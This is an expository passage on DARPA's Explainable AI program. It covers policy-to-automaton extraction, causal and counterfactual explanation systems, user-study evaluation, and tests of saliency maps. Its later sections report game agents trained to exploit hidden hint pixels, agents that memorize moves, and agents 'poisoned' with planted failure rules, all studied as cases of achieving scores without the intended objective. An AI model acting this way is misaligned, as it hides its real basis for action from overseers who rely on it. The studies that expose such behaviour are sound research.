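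Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted recurrent neural network policies into finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and observation. They used Moore machines, in which each state also has an action attached. A small machine can be drawn on one page, with circles for states and arrows for the transitions between them.

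To convert the trained policy, Koul and colleagues first ran it and recorded its memory and its processed observations at each step. They then trained two small networks, one on the memory records and one on the observation records, to compress each list of numbers into a short code of −1s, 0s and 1s and reconstruct the original list from it. They inserted these networks into the policy so that everything it remembered or observed passed through a code. Where performance dropped, they retrained the combined network to match the original policy's action probabilities.

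They then ran the modified policy again and listed every code that occurred and every transition between codes. With 64 units there are 3⁶⁴ possible memory codes, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰, but a policy for the video game Pong used only 380. Finally, a standard algorithm merged interchangeable states, meaning states that had the same action attached and that no later sequence of observations would lead to different actions.

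Koul and colleagues first checked the method on simple tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. It recovered that machine exactly in 11 of 12 trials. They then applied it to six Atari games. These are the results with 64 units for memory and 100 for observations:

| Game | States before merging | States after merging | Distinct observations after merging | Score of original policy | Score of machine |
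|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 380 | 4 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 49 | 33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173 | 13 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,898 | 8 | 30 | 773 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495 | 8 | 29 | 1,820 | 1,335 |

The Freeway policy moved up at every step. The Bowling machine had 33 states but only one observation, so its moves did not depend on the screen. It played an opening sequence of moves and then repeated a loop, which is hard to notice by watching the game.

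In Breakout, the machine lost almost half the score because it never pressed the button that a player needs to continue after clearing the first board. That button press was so rare in the recordings that the compression networks had not learned to reproduce it. This is a serious weakness for a user who wants to know when an agent will fail, since failures are often rare too.

The small machines were also harder to interpret than they looked. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging combined moments of play that a person would consider unrelated into the same state. They went back to the unmerged machines and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing a long unbranched run of states with a single arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depended on what the agent observed.

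In one Pong machine, this left a single decision point, which the agent reached once per round. The branch it took depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Danesh and colleagues removed all but one of the branches, and the machine still scored the maximum of 21.

Danesh and colleagues repeated this for seven Atari games, deleting the least-used branches first and keeping a deletion if it didn't lower the score. This removed every decision point in all seven games, including all 102 in one Space Invaders machine. A fixed list of button presses scored as well as the original machine. They compare such a policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good roads by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature affects which road the driver takes, but the driver doesn't need it to choose a good one.

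This is a problem for saliency maps of game-playing agents. A map of the Pong policy would highlight the ball and the paddles, and nearly anyone would conclude that the agent was tracking the ball to hit it.

However, these versions of the games were deterministic, meaning the same button presses always produce the same result, so a fixed list of presses could always be enough. The pruned machine is also a different policy from the network. The network did react to the ball's position, and pruning doesn't show what it would have done if the ball had started somewhere new. Danesh and colleagues accept that such a list must exist, but they had expected a trained network to make more meaningful use of what it observed.

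Randomness made the method much less useful. In Lunar Lander, pruning only reduced one machine's decision points from 195 to 184, and the remaining diagram had 1,387 states. In randomized Atari games, each episode passed through mostly different states, and the method produced no readable diagram. The clearest success was CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The pruned machine had two decision points and switched between pushing left and right mainly according to how fast the pole was tipping.

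For this method, the designer needs to supply only a trained recurrent policy and a simulator to run it in. A person then has to work out what each state means, which Koul and colleagues did not fully attempt for any of the Atari games. A machine can be useful without this interpretation because a computer can check it against a written requirement. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts the compression step to extract controllers for that purpose.

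### CAMEL

The Charles River team, which included researchers from the University of Massachusetts and Brown University, built CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) to explain an agent by cause and effect. As Gunning and Aha describe it, a person defines concepts that matter in the task, such as an enemy or a pedestrian. CAMEL looks for traces of these concepts inside the network, then systematically adds and removes them and records how the output changes. From these experiments it builds a causal model, a set of probabilities for what the network will do given which concepts are present.

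Charles River Analytics explains an agent's actions with counterfactuals, statements about what the agent would have done in a different situation. In one example, a user asks why the agent attacked and learns that it would have retreated if a certain enemy's health had been 50 percent higher. The team needed a separate causal model to answer questions about objects because a network's inputs are pixels. For example, changing a few pixels at random doesn't show whether a vision system would have detected a pedestrian in brighter clothes.

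*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes what went wrong. The researchers began with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player paints the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. Their agent finished most or all of the first level and seemed to play cleverly, sometimes heading straight for an enemy and turning away at the last moment. They expected explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy". But CAMEL's output made no sense, and the agent's reactions to altered situations followed no consistent pattern.

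Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that after a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the game-playing agent instead of the explanation software. When they removed enemies, painted some lines in advance or moved the player to other parts of the grid, the score collapsed. Removing even one enemy hurt the agent's performance, and removing more hurt it further, although fewer enemies should make the game easier. The agent had been using the enemies as cues for which memorized move to make next. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who leaves the stage because the script says to and doesn't know what to do if the scene changes.

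They took this to mean that some behavior has no meaningful explanation. That seems slightly too strong, since "it has memorized its moves and uses the enemies as cues" is a very useful explanation, and they found it with the same kind of intervention that CAMEL relies on. But it explains the agent as a whole and doesn't give a user a sensible reason for any single move, as CAMEL was built to do.

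Druce and colleagues also found memorization outside Amidar. They tested several algorithms in other environments, and all of them did badly when conditions differed even slightly from training. More variety in training helped. In CoinRun, a game designed to generate many different levels, one algorithm handled 90 percent of new levels after training on 10,000 variants, and the algorithm they had used for Amidar handled 80 percent.

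For a time the team had a more modest goal, which was to explain how far to trust the Amidar agent. As the game went on, Druce, Harradon and Tittle plotted the gap between the reward the agent predicted and the reward it obtained. They also plotted the distance from the current situation to the most similar one in training, measured using the network's internal signals. The display also showed how the agent would fare if someone moved the player or altered the grid. In a test with 18 people, those who had the display rated the system's usefulness at 4.02 out of 5, against 2.67 for those who did not, but they were not clearly better at predicting how well the agent would do.

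The team then moved to the strategy game StarCraft II, where a person and an agent could work together. The first scenario was too complicated. Users had no background in AI and about an hour with the explanations, and no system could have explained everything the agent might do in that time. *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, an entry in the program's public toolkit, XAITK, describes a simpler map where the user can defend a base alone or hand a squad of marines to the agent.

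For this map, the team defined variables such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen and fitted a causal model to several hundred episodes. XAITK reports that the model was over 99 percent accurate on data held back from training. This accuracy does not establish that the model's counterfactuals are correct, because they describe situations that did not occur. Similarly, a model of the Amidar agent could have predicted its moves in ordinary play but been wrong about what the agent would do if an enemy were removed.

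Even a correct causal model leaves too many counterfactuals to choose from. A large change to one variable might alter the agent's action, and so might small changes to several. Druce and colleagues illustrate the problem with a philosopher's example of flowers that die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure seems like an explanation. The team did not find a general way to automate that judgment.

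Some of the difficulties came from the users. The team recruited people who had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and were used to the computer opponents in commercial games. Some described the agent as scared of big enemies, or credited it with elaborate tactics when it was only attacking whatever was nearest. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail in that way. The team had to ask participants to read explanations aloud and reflect on them before letting them explore on their own.

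In the final study, people understood the agent better and played better with it after seeing CAMEL's explanations. The team had "poisoned" the agents with rules for when to fail. Under one rule, an agent stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd. Participants who understood the rule used their own units to lure enemies out of that quarter.

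The planted rules make this a fair test of whether people can learn and use a correct explanation, but an easy test of whether CAMEL can find one. The rules combined the position, health and numbers of units, the same sort of variables used to build the causal model. The Amidar agent's real weakness, by contrast, came from training, and nobody had chosen it to fit the terms used in the explanations.

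The designer has to supply that vocabulary for CAMEL. For experiments like those on Amidar, the designer also has to supply a simulator in which one thing can change while everything else stays the same. The team had to build an emulator to alter Amidar. According to Gunning and Aha, the team also applied CAMEL to a classifier that detects pedestrians in photographs. But its work on agents was limited to games, and the StarCraft II version works only on the team's own map.

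### COGLE

PARC's system, COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), explained the behavior of drones delivering supplies to field units in simulated mountains. Its designers had the broadest aims of the autonomy teams described here. According to Gunning and Aha's summary, they wanted an explanation to convey what information a system uses, whether it understands how things work, and what its goals are.

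"Common ground" meant a shared vocabulary. A user and a drone's software may categorize things differently, so PARC wanted them to agree on the terms used in explanations and what those terms meant. COGLE had three layers for this. The first used neural networks that learned to fly missions and to group states and actions into more general patterns. The second used a cognitive model, a program built to imitate human memory and reasoning, to link those patterns to symbols that people use. The third presented the explanations, for example by dividing a flight path on a map into segments and explaining each one.

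The designers also organized what a drone knew about its task into levels, with local actions at the bottom and longer-range ones at the top. This hierarchy guided training and testing, so that a user could ask which skills a drone had mastered.

By the end of the program, the user's task was to decide which of two drones was better for a given mission. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes three kinds of explanation. "What" explanations compared in words what each drone does on the mission, and "where" explanations marked hazards on a map. "Why" explanations attributed the difference to the drones' competencies, which the team had worked out by altering missions and observing the results.

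An agent's competencies are different from its goals. If one drone skirts a ridge and another clips it, saying that the first is better at avoiding obstacles gives a reason to choose it, but doesn't explain whether the second failed to detect the ridge or had learned to accept the risk for a shorter flight. The person choosing a drone may not care which it was, but conveying the system's goals, as originally planned, would have required knowing.

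The explanations also helped users less than PARC had hoped. In the team's study, people saw them after making each choice and were supposed to learn gradually to judge the drones for themselves, but the effect was small. Stefik and colleagues concluded that it would be better to show explanations before the decision, as advice on the mission at hand, because a mission combines too many interacting factors for people to learn general rules from a few examples.

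COGLE required the most preparation of these methods, because someone had to define the shared terms, arrange the drone's knowledge into levels and decide which competencies to test. The drones flew in a simplified grid-like simulator and in another based on ArduPilot, autopilot software for real drones. The second simulator was closer to an actual vehicle than the other teams' Atari games were, but PARC still tested its explanations on simulated missions.

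## How the Explainable AI program was judged

DARPA made every team test its system on users, which is how PARC learned that its explanations taught people very little. The explanations were supposed to help someone do a job, and only psychological experiments could show whether they did. Gunning and Aha admit that an automatic score for explainability would be convenient.

### What the teams had to measure

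The evaluators checked the accuracy of each underlying model in the usual way. For the explanations, they had five further measures:

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance |
| Satisfaction | How complete, accurate and useful users say it is |
| Mental model | Whether users understand the system and can predict what it will do in new situations |
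| Task performance | Whether users do their own job better |
| Appropriate trust | Whether users know when to rely on the system and when not to |

The Florida team arranged these in a causal chain. A good explanation satisfies the user and improves their mental model of the system. A better mental model improves their work with the system and gives them a sounder basis for trusting it.

The chain is a hypothesis, and any step in it can fail. Suppose the delivery drone that heads for bright patches displays the message "landing here because the pad is clear". An operator might rate this explanation highly and trust the drone more, but still fail to predict that it will land on a wet tin roof. Satisfaction would rise while trust became less appropriate. The mental-model and trust measures are therefore much more informative about an explanation than users' ratings are.

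DARPA treated the ability to find and correct the system's errors as "extra credit". The last of the six questions in Gunning's briefing to bidders was about this ability.

Each evaluation was to compare up to four conditions. People would use the explainable system with its explanations, without them, or with only some of them, and a control group would use the best conventional system that offered no explanations. Leaving out some explanations shows which ones matter.

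A control group using a conventional system is necessary because an explainable model may be less accurate than a conventional one. Suppose analysts judge 60 percent of alerts correctly with a conventional system, 55 percent with an explainable system whose explanations are switched off, and 63 percent with the explanations on. The explanations improve the analysts' accuracy by 8 points, but switching from the conventional system to the explainable one improves it by only 3.

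### What happened to the plan

DARPA scheduled three rounds of evaluation, the first in fall 2018. The last two were to compare the systems on common problems set by the evaluator, but DARPA dropped the common problems. In a 2021 retrospective on the program in *Applied AI Letters*, David Gunning, Eric Vorm, Jennifer Yunyan Wang and Matt Turek write that it soon became clear that exploring many approaches across many kinds of problem would be more valuable. This makes sense, because a map of a photograph and a diagram of a game-playing policy have few tasks in common. But the program's results don't show whether, for example, reward decomposition helps users more than CAMEL's counterfactuals do, because the teams tested them with different agents, users and tasks.

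The Florida team did not produce a computer model for predicting how well an explanation works, a goal the retrospective called "a bridge too far". It produced descriptive models instead, such as the chain above, which helped the other teams design their experiments. Researchers can use a descriptive model to decide what to measure but not to predict the result, so anyone who invents a new kind of explanation still has to test it on people.

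In the final year, Vorm's evaluation team at the Naval Research Laboratory introduced an explanation scoring system which, despite its name, rated the design of the user studies. The evaluators judged whether each study's task, subject area, explanations, interface, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis met the standards of research on human subjects. This is a sensible way to raise the quality of evidence, but the scores don't measure whether the explanations worked. A careful study that found an explanation useless could score higher than a careless one with a positive result.

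About 12,700 people took part in the experiments. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked through the studies on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A local ethics board and then a Defense Department office reviewed each study.

### Saliency maps against reward bars

One of the most informative supervised studies was *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), from Oregon State University and funded by DARPA. It compared two kinds of explanation for the same agent. Saliency maps showed which features of the game most affected the agent's predictions. Reward bars showed how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action, using the decomposition described in the previous section.

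The researchers built a simple strategy game because StarCraft II offers so many possible actions that participants might each have paid attention to different decisions. In the simple game, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and must attack whatever is in one of the four quadrants around it. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged.

The 124 participants came from the university. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Ninety-seven participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers divided the participants into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither.

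In a two-hour session, each person went through the same 14 decisions. They predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did and whatever explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked. The researchers graded these descriptions on a scale where 100 meant identifying four basic facts, such as that the agent tries to maximize its score. They added a little for finer points and subtracted a little for mistakes.

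People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points, or three quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. Neither explanation alone was significantly better than none. When the groups were pooled, people who saw reward bars did better than those who did not (p = 0.012), while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

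The predictions were much less encouraging. Results varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved as the session went on. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both explanations tried to consider the tank's own health, the status of each target and the enemies' health, and predicted wrongly.

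Reward bars did help people understand the agent's strange habit of ignoring enemy tanks unless it had nothing else to attack, even when a tank was threatening an ally. In all three situations with an enemy tank, the two groups that saw reward bars predicted its choice better than the two that did not. Even so, 77 percent of all participants got one of these decisions wrong.

People who saw reward bars also rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.54). Some people who saw both complained that they couldn't work out which part mattered.

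In the experiment, explanations therefore had a mixed effect on people's mental models of the agent. They helped people describe the agent but did not reliably help the same people predict what it would do. An operator needs to make that prediction when deciding whether to send a vehicle on a mission.

The agent also had a flaw that the researchers had not planted. It predicted large penalties for damaging allies even when it was attacking enemies. During training it had sometimes attacked allies at random to explore, and its predictions still included the penalties for those attacks, although it no longer made them. The reward bars accurately showed these mistaken predictions, but only eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw the bars mentioned the error, and none of the other participants did.

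Part of the problem may lie in how researchers score predictions. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues argued in *Loss in Value* (2025) that marking each prediction right or wrong throws away useful information. They instead measured the difference between the value the agent assigned to its own move and the value it assigned to the move the user predicted. If the agent values its own move at 10, a user who predicts a move it values at 9.9 has nearly understood the agent, while a user who predicts a move it values at 2 has not.

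In an experiment with 69 people using an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, this measure showed visible differences between two sets of explanations on six of 17 predictions, while right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference on one. More explanation did not always lead to better scores on the finer measure. A display listing the agent's five best options for its previous move helped when the game continued in a similar way, but when the situation changed, people kept choosing from the old list.

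### Reviewing the agent's decisions

The Oregon State researchers began to suspect that people needed help using the explanations. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe what led to this suspicion in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. They first wondered whether people struggled to understand the agent coherently because the agent had no coherent model of its own world. So they built a new agent that predicts how a game will develop and searches through possible moves and replies, as a chess program does. Its explanation was a drawing of that search.

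In a small comparison with 22 people, those who saw the agent's search made 48 comments about its reasoning that drew on the explanation, while those who saw only its immediate options made 20. But both groups had to invent their own way of studying the agent, so the researchers looked for a ready-made procedure. They found one in the after-action review, which the US Army has used since the 1970s to learn from training exercises.

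In their version, a facilitator first describes the game and the agent's objective. At each decision under review, the user considers what should happen, then records what did happen, why it happened and what they learned. At the end, the user draws general lessons about the agent. The researchers think it is important to ask people for a prediction before showing them the explanation, because this stops them from passively accepting whatever the agent does.

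They then ran a controlled experiment to test whether the procedure helps people find flaws in the agent's reasoning. The participants knew strategy games but had no background in AI, and took part by video because of the pandemic. Everyone had the same explanations, but only one group followed the review procedure. The agent had ten known flaws, all of which had arisen naturally rather than been planted.

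People who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, against 6.3 for the others (p < 0.0001). *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports that those who followed it did better on all ten flaws and were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular one. A larger share of their reports also identified real flaws, which would not have happened if the extra questions had only prompted more guessing.

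This is probably the most useful practical result from the user studies discussed here. It is evidence for the procedure but not for the explanations, because no group followed the procedure without seeing the explanations. Such a group might also have found many of the flaws. The flaws also had to be visible in the search drawing, which showed the agent's predictions much more fully than most of the program's other methods could.

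### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

The analysts DARPA had in mind would mostly work with classifiers. The Rutgers team was developing Bayesian teaching for this purpose and tested it with colleagues at two other universities. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) divided 631 people among 15 conditions. Each person saw about 150 images and had to say which of two labels a standard classifier had given each one.

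Some people saw only the image. Others also saw four training images chosen to teach them what the classifier would do, and saliency maps that are mathematically equivalent to RISE. The table gives the share of the classifier's answers that people predicted correctly.

| | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
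| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so people without explanations did no better than chance. Yang and colleagues attribute this to what they call belief projection, in which people assume the classifier sees what they see. Someone who recognizes a barn predicts that the classifier will label it a barn. The experiment contained twice as many classifier errors as correct answers, so a person who always predicted the true label would have scored only 33 percent. Explanations made people more willing to consider that the classifier had made a mistake.

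The overall improvement depends heavily on that unusual mix. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right three times out of four, people would correctly predict 72 percent of its answers without explanations and 70 percent with them. Explanations would improve the overall score only if the classifier were wrong on more than about 36 percent of images, and few people would want to use a classifier that bad. With a better classifier, an analyst might still accept more unnecessary doubts to catch more errors, because a missed error can do far more harm.

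Much of the gain also seems to come from people expecting errors more often in general. With explanations, they expected an error in 44 percent of the cases that had one, up from 33 percent, but also in 21 percent of the cases that had none, up from 15 percent. Calculated from the averages in the table, d′ rises only from about 0.60 to 0.65. This standard statistic measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart, separately from any general leaning toward one answer.

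Across all the conditions, the saliency maps helped people catch errors. Adding examples made no significant difference overall, though well-chosen examples did better than random ones when the classifier was right. In those cases, the team's mathematical model of the learner could also predict which sets of examples would help people, a small version of what the Florida team had hoped to build. It could not do this when the classifier was wrong, and those cases matter most to someone looking for mistakes.

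### Systems that take advice

Berkeley's researchers found that advisability, the ability of a system to take advice from its user, increased users' trust beyond what explanations achieved. The retrospective calls this result "intriguing" but doesn't give a sample or an effect size.

It makes sense that people would prefer such a system, because being able to tell a self-driving car to slow down near schools is more useful to a passenger than only being able to read why it didn't. Such a system is also a step toward letting users correct a system's errors.

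But an increase in trust is good only if the system is trustworthy. If the car acknowledges the advice and then drives past the next school at full speed, a passenger who trusts it more is worse off. To meet the program's own measure of success, a study would have to show that people trust an advisable system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

### The program's own verdict

Four people who had worked on XAI wrote the retrospective, so they knew the work well but were judging their own program. Gunning created the program and managed it until 2019, and Turek managed it after him. Vorm led the evaluation, and Wang supported DARPA's programs as a contractor.

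DARPA had assumed that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain, and wanted to give designers a range of compromises between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and his co-authors report that, by the end of the program, the teams had some evidence that making a system explain itself can improve its performance. Training a network to give reasons as well as answers adds a term to its loss, and the extra information can push it toward more useful features. They say that this may not hold in every case and that much work remains to establish when it does.

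They are more confident about research methods. They write that the program "demonstrated definitively" the importance of careful user studies, and that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in how people use computers. They also credit XAI with a more realistic understanding of explanation, a set of new techniques and a surge of research outside the program.

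Gunning and his co-authors concede that there is no universal method of explanation, because different users need different things. A doctor would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and a system that could adjust its explanations in this way was still well beyond the state of the art. They also concede that much more work is needed on measuring whether an explanation is effective, even after four years of a program built around such measurements.

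They give no overall figure for how much explanations improved users' mental models, performance or trust, and could hardly have calculated one, because the eleven teams worked on different problems. The studies above suggest that explanations had real but uneven effects. Explanations helped people describe an agent and made them more alert to a classifier's errors, but helped them much less in predicting what a system would do. Of the program's stated aims, helping users understand AI systems has the best evidence.

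### Outside judgments

XAI looks better in comparison with the rest of its field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) examines how often researchers test explanations on people. The team, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that serves the Defense Department, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. They narrowed these to 253 by searching for terms that suggested human testing, then read them. Of the 253, 128 included tests of their method on people, or 0.7 percent of the original total. Suh said the team had expected 30 or 40 percent, according to the laboratory.

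The true figure is almost certainly higher than 0.7 percent. The narrower search looked in titles and abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" followed closely by one such as "evaluation", "test" or "feedback". The list did not include "study", so a paper that reported a "user study" and used none of the other phrases would have been excluded before anyone read it.

Suh and colleagues point out that even if the figure were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7 percent. They also cite two smaller reviews, which probably give a better estimate. A review of 300 papers from leading conferences found that one in five tested explanations on users, and a review of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning found that 17 did no user testing. All of the reviews indicate that most researchers who propose a way to explain AI don't test whether it helps people understand the AI.

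Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues did find were poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't say how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Some researchers just asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. The Naval Research Laboratory's scoring system covered these aspects of a study, so its focus on design was well placed.

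The comparison also qualifies the claim that XAI stimulated the field. Research on explanation grew, but DARPA's requirement to test on people spread much less than the methods did. A program manager can make user studies a condition of funding, but journals and conferences have mostly not required them for publication.

Specialists who met in 2025 to discuss how to evaluate explanations were still struggling with the same problem, according to *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on the meeting. Looking back at the 2016 vision of explainable AI, Stumpf concluded that many studies never involve people and that the field lacks consistent measures for those that do. Another participant had found nearly 250 properties proposed in 160 publications for judging explanations, many of which overlapped or were the same property under different names. A third noted that researchers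 rarely repeat one another's experiments.

The group recommended measuring what users think they understand separately from what they do understand, because a person who is wrongly confident may rely on a system too much. It also recommended checking that an explanation is faithful to the model before testing it on people. XAI's five measures did not include a separate one for faithfulness. Users' predictions test it only indirectly, since a false explanation can still lead to correct predictions in familiar situations.

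### What is still in use

Researchers have continued to use and cite the program's measures. The Florida team's leader, Robert Hoffman, and three colleagues published a set of them in 2018 and a revised version in 2023. Hamid and colleagues describe this as perhaps the most widely cited work on evaluating explanations. It recommends several ways to assess a user's mental model of a system, including asking the user to predict the system's behavior, draw a diagram of how it works and explain it in their own words. Oregon State's researchers still used prediction and written descriptions in their 2025 work, which had other funders.

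DARPA also wanted the program to produce software that others could use. The teams' code, papers and lessons went into the XAI Toolkit (XAITK), a public website intended for anyone who has to check and understand an AI system before relying on it. In May 2022 the Pentagon's office for operational testing posted a short summary of the program, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), which lists Turek as project lead. It restates the aim of giving developers a choice of methods but includes no results.

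Explainable AI work reached the Defense Department in a more practical way through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). This program of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office produces open-source tools for testing AI models, especially those that classify images or detect objects in them. Kitware, a software company that had been part of the Berkeley-led team, develops the toolkit's saliency package and has adapted it to work with JATIC's other tools. The package includes RISE and a version of it for object detectors. Outside the department, RISE remains a standard baseline for new saliency methods, including PhaseWin in 2026.

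The people who use these tools are mostly engineers and researchers, not the analysts and operators DARPA described in 2016. The methods may suit engineers better, because an engineer can run a saliency map on thousands of images, compare it with other evidence and investigate anything odd, while an operator has to decide about one case. But a testing program's use of saliency maps does not settle the doubts about their faithfulness.

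## Whether the explanation methods could reveal a system's objectives

An explanation reveals a system's actual objective if it lets someone distinguish a system that pursues what its designers specified from one that only gets the same results in training. DARPA never asked the XAI teams to test for this, but several researchers, some with DARPA funding, built or found agents that scored well for the wrong reasons. Their experiments show whether an explanation would have exposed these agents.

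### Agents that read hints

The most encouraging result came from Oregon State University, where Greydanus, Koul and colleagues used saliency maps to identify game-playing agents that were cheating (*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, 2017). The paper credits a DARPA contract without naming the program, though Oregon State had a team in XAI.

RISE blacks out many random parts of an image at once. This method blurs one small region of the screen at a time and measures how much the policy changes. The network gives each action a raw score, which a final step converts into a probability. If z(I) is the list of scores for screen I, and I′ is the same screen blurred around pixel (i, j), the importance of that pixel is half the sum of the squared changes in the scores:

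S(i, j) = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

Suppose an agent scores "left" at 2.0 and "right" at 1.0. If blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.0 and 1.5, the ball's importance is ½ × (1.0² + 0.5²) = 0.625. If blurring a brick changes just one score by 0.1, the brick's importance is 0.005. The researchers chose a blur because a plain gray patch adds its own edges and colors, which the network might react to.

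The researchers added a few pixels to the top of the screen in three games and trained agents to copy the moves of a strong player. For the cheating agents, the extra pixels indicated the strong player's most likely move, while for the control agents they were random. All the agents reached at least the human baseline score, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games.

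Thirty-one students then watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and judged which had the more robust strategy.

| Students' choice | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that read hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18. Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the change could come from watching the agents twice. But the students generally said they switched because one agent was looking mostly at "the green dots", which were the hints.

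The maps therefore revealed something that the agents' behavior did not. But they were easy to interpret because the hints sat in a fixed place and served no other purpose, so a bright spot there had only one possible meaning. The researchers had also trained both kinds of agent to copy the same player, so the agents differed in the information they used but not in their objective. A map for the delivery drone that lands on bright patches would be much harder to interpret, because in every training scene it would highlight the landing pad, just as it would for a drone that looks for pads.

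Greydanus and colleagues also found faults that nobody had planted. Their Pong agent usually won with a shot the computer opponent couldn't return. When they watched it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. The maps showed that the agent responded to almost nothing but its own paddle while lining up the shot. They concluded that it was repeating a precise sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. This fits the later finding by Danesh and colleagues that a fixed list of button presses can play such games just as well.

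In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed that some poorly performing agents were not tracking the ghosts that chase the player. This led the researchers to examine the reward, and they noticed that an agent caught by a ghost received zero rather than a penalty. The maps helped them find this weakness in the specified objective, but they had to look at the reward itself to see it.

### Moving the tunnel

Most such readings of saliency maps are untested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that relied on saliency maps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in total. Every claim treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behavior. Only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps from other runs of the game.

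Some of the claims were not testable. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove this.

A more testable claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball get behind it and score quickly by bouncing along the top. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. This explanation is a good test case because it is a claim about the agent's objective.

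Atrey and colleagues first turned the claim into a testable prediction: if the agent has learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel and hit the ball toward it, the map should highlight the tunnel wherever it is. They then used ToyBox, a re-creation of several Atari games that lets an experimenter edit the game's state and redraw the screen. Moving the bricks in ToyBox produces a normal screen, whereas a blur produces a picture that the game could never display, and a network's reaction to such a picture may mean little.

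The tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the highlight still didn't follow the tunnel. The highlight's strength depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, which makes it poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

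The test measured the maps, not where the agent sent the ball, so it does not prove that the agent ignores tunnels. An agent could in principle aim at every tunnel without its maps showing it. In either case, the original map was bad evidence of the agent's aim.

The second test used Amidar, the game in which the Charles River agent had memorized its moves. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. Each change altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, but the maps stayed nearly the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant, so the maps did not track all the ways the agent's play depended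 on the score display.

The third test checked an impression the researchers had formed while watching Amidar. Enemies seemed to become more salient as they got closer, which would suggest that the agent was watching out for them. The researchers compared the enemies' distance with their salience over 1,000 frames and found no substantial relationship. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also made almost no difference to their salience. The researchers had misread the saliency maps even though they knew the game well and were already suspicious of such maps.

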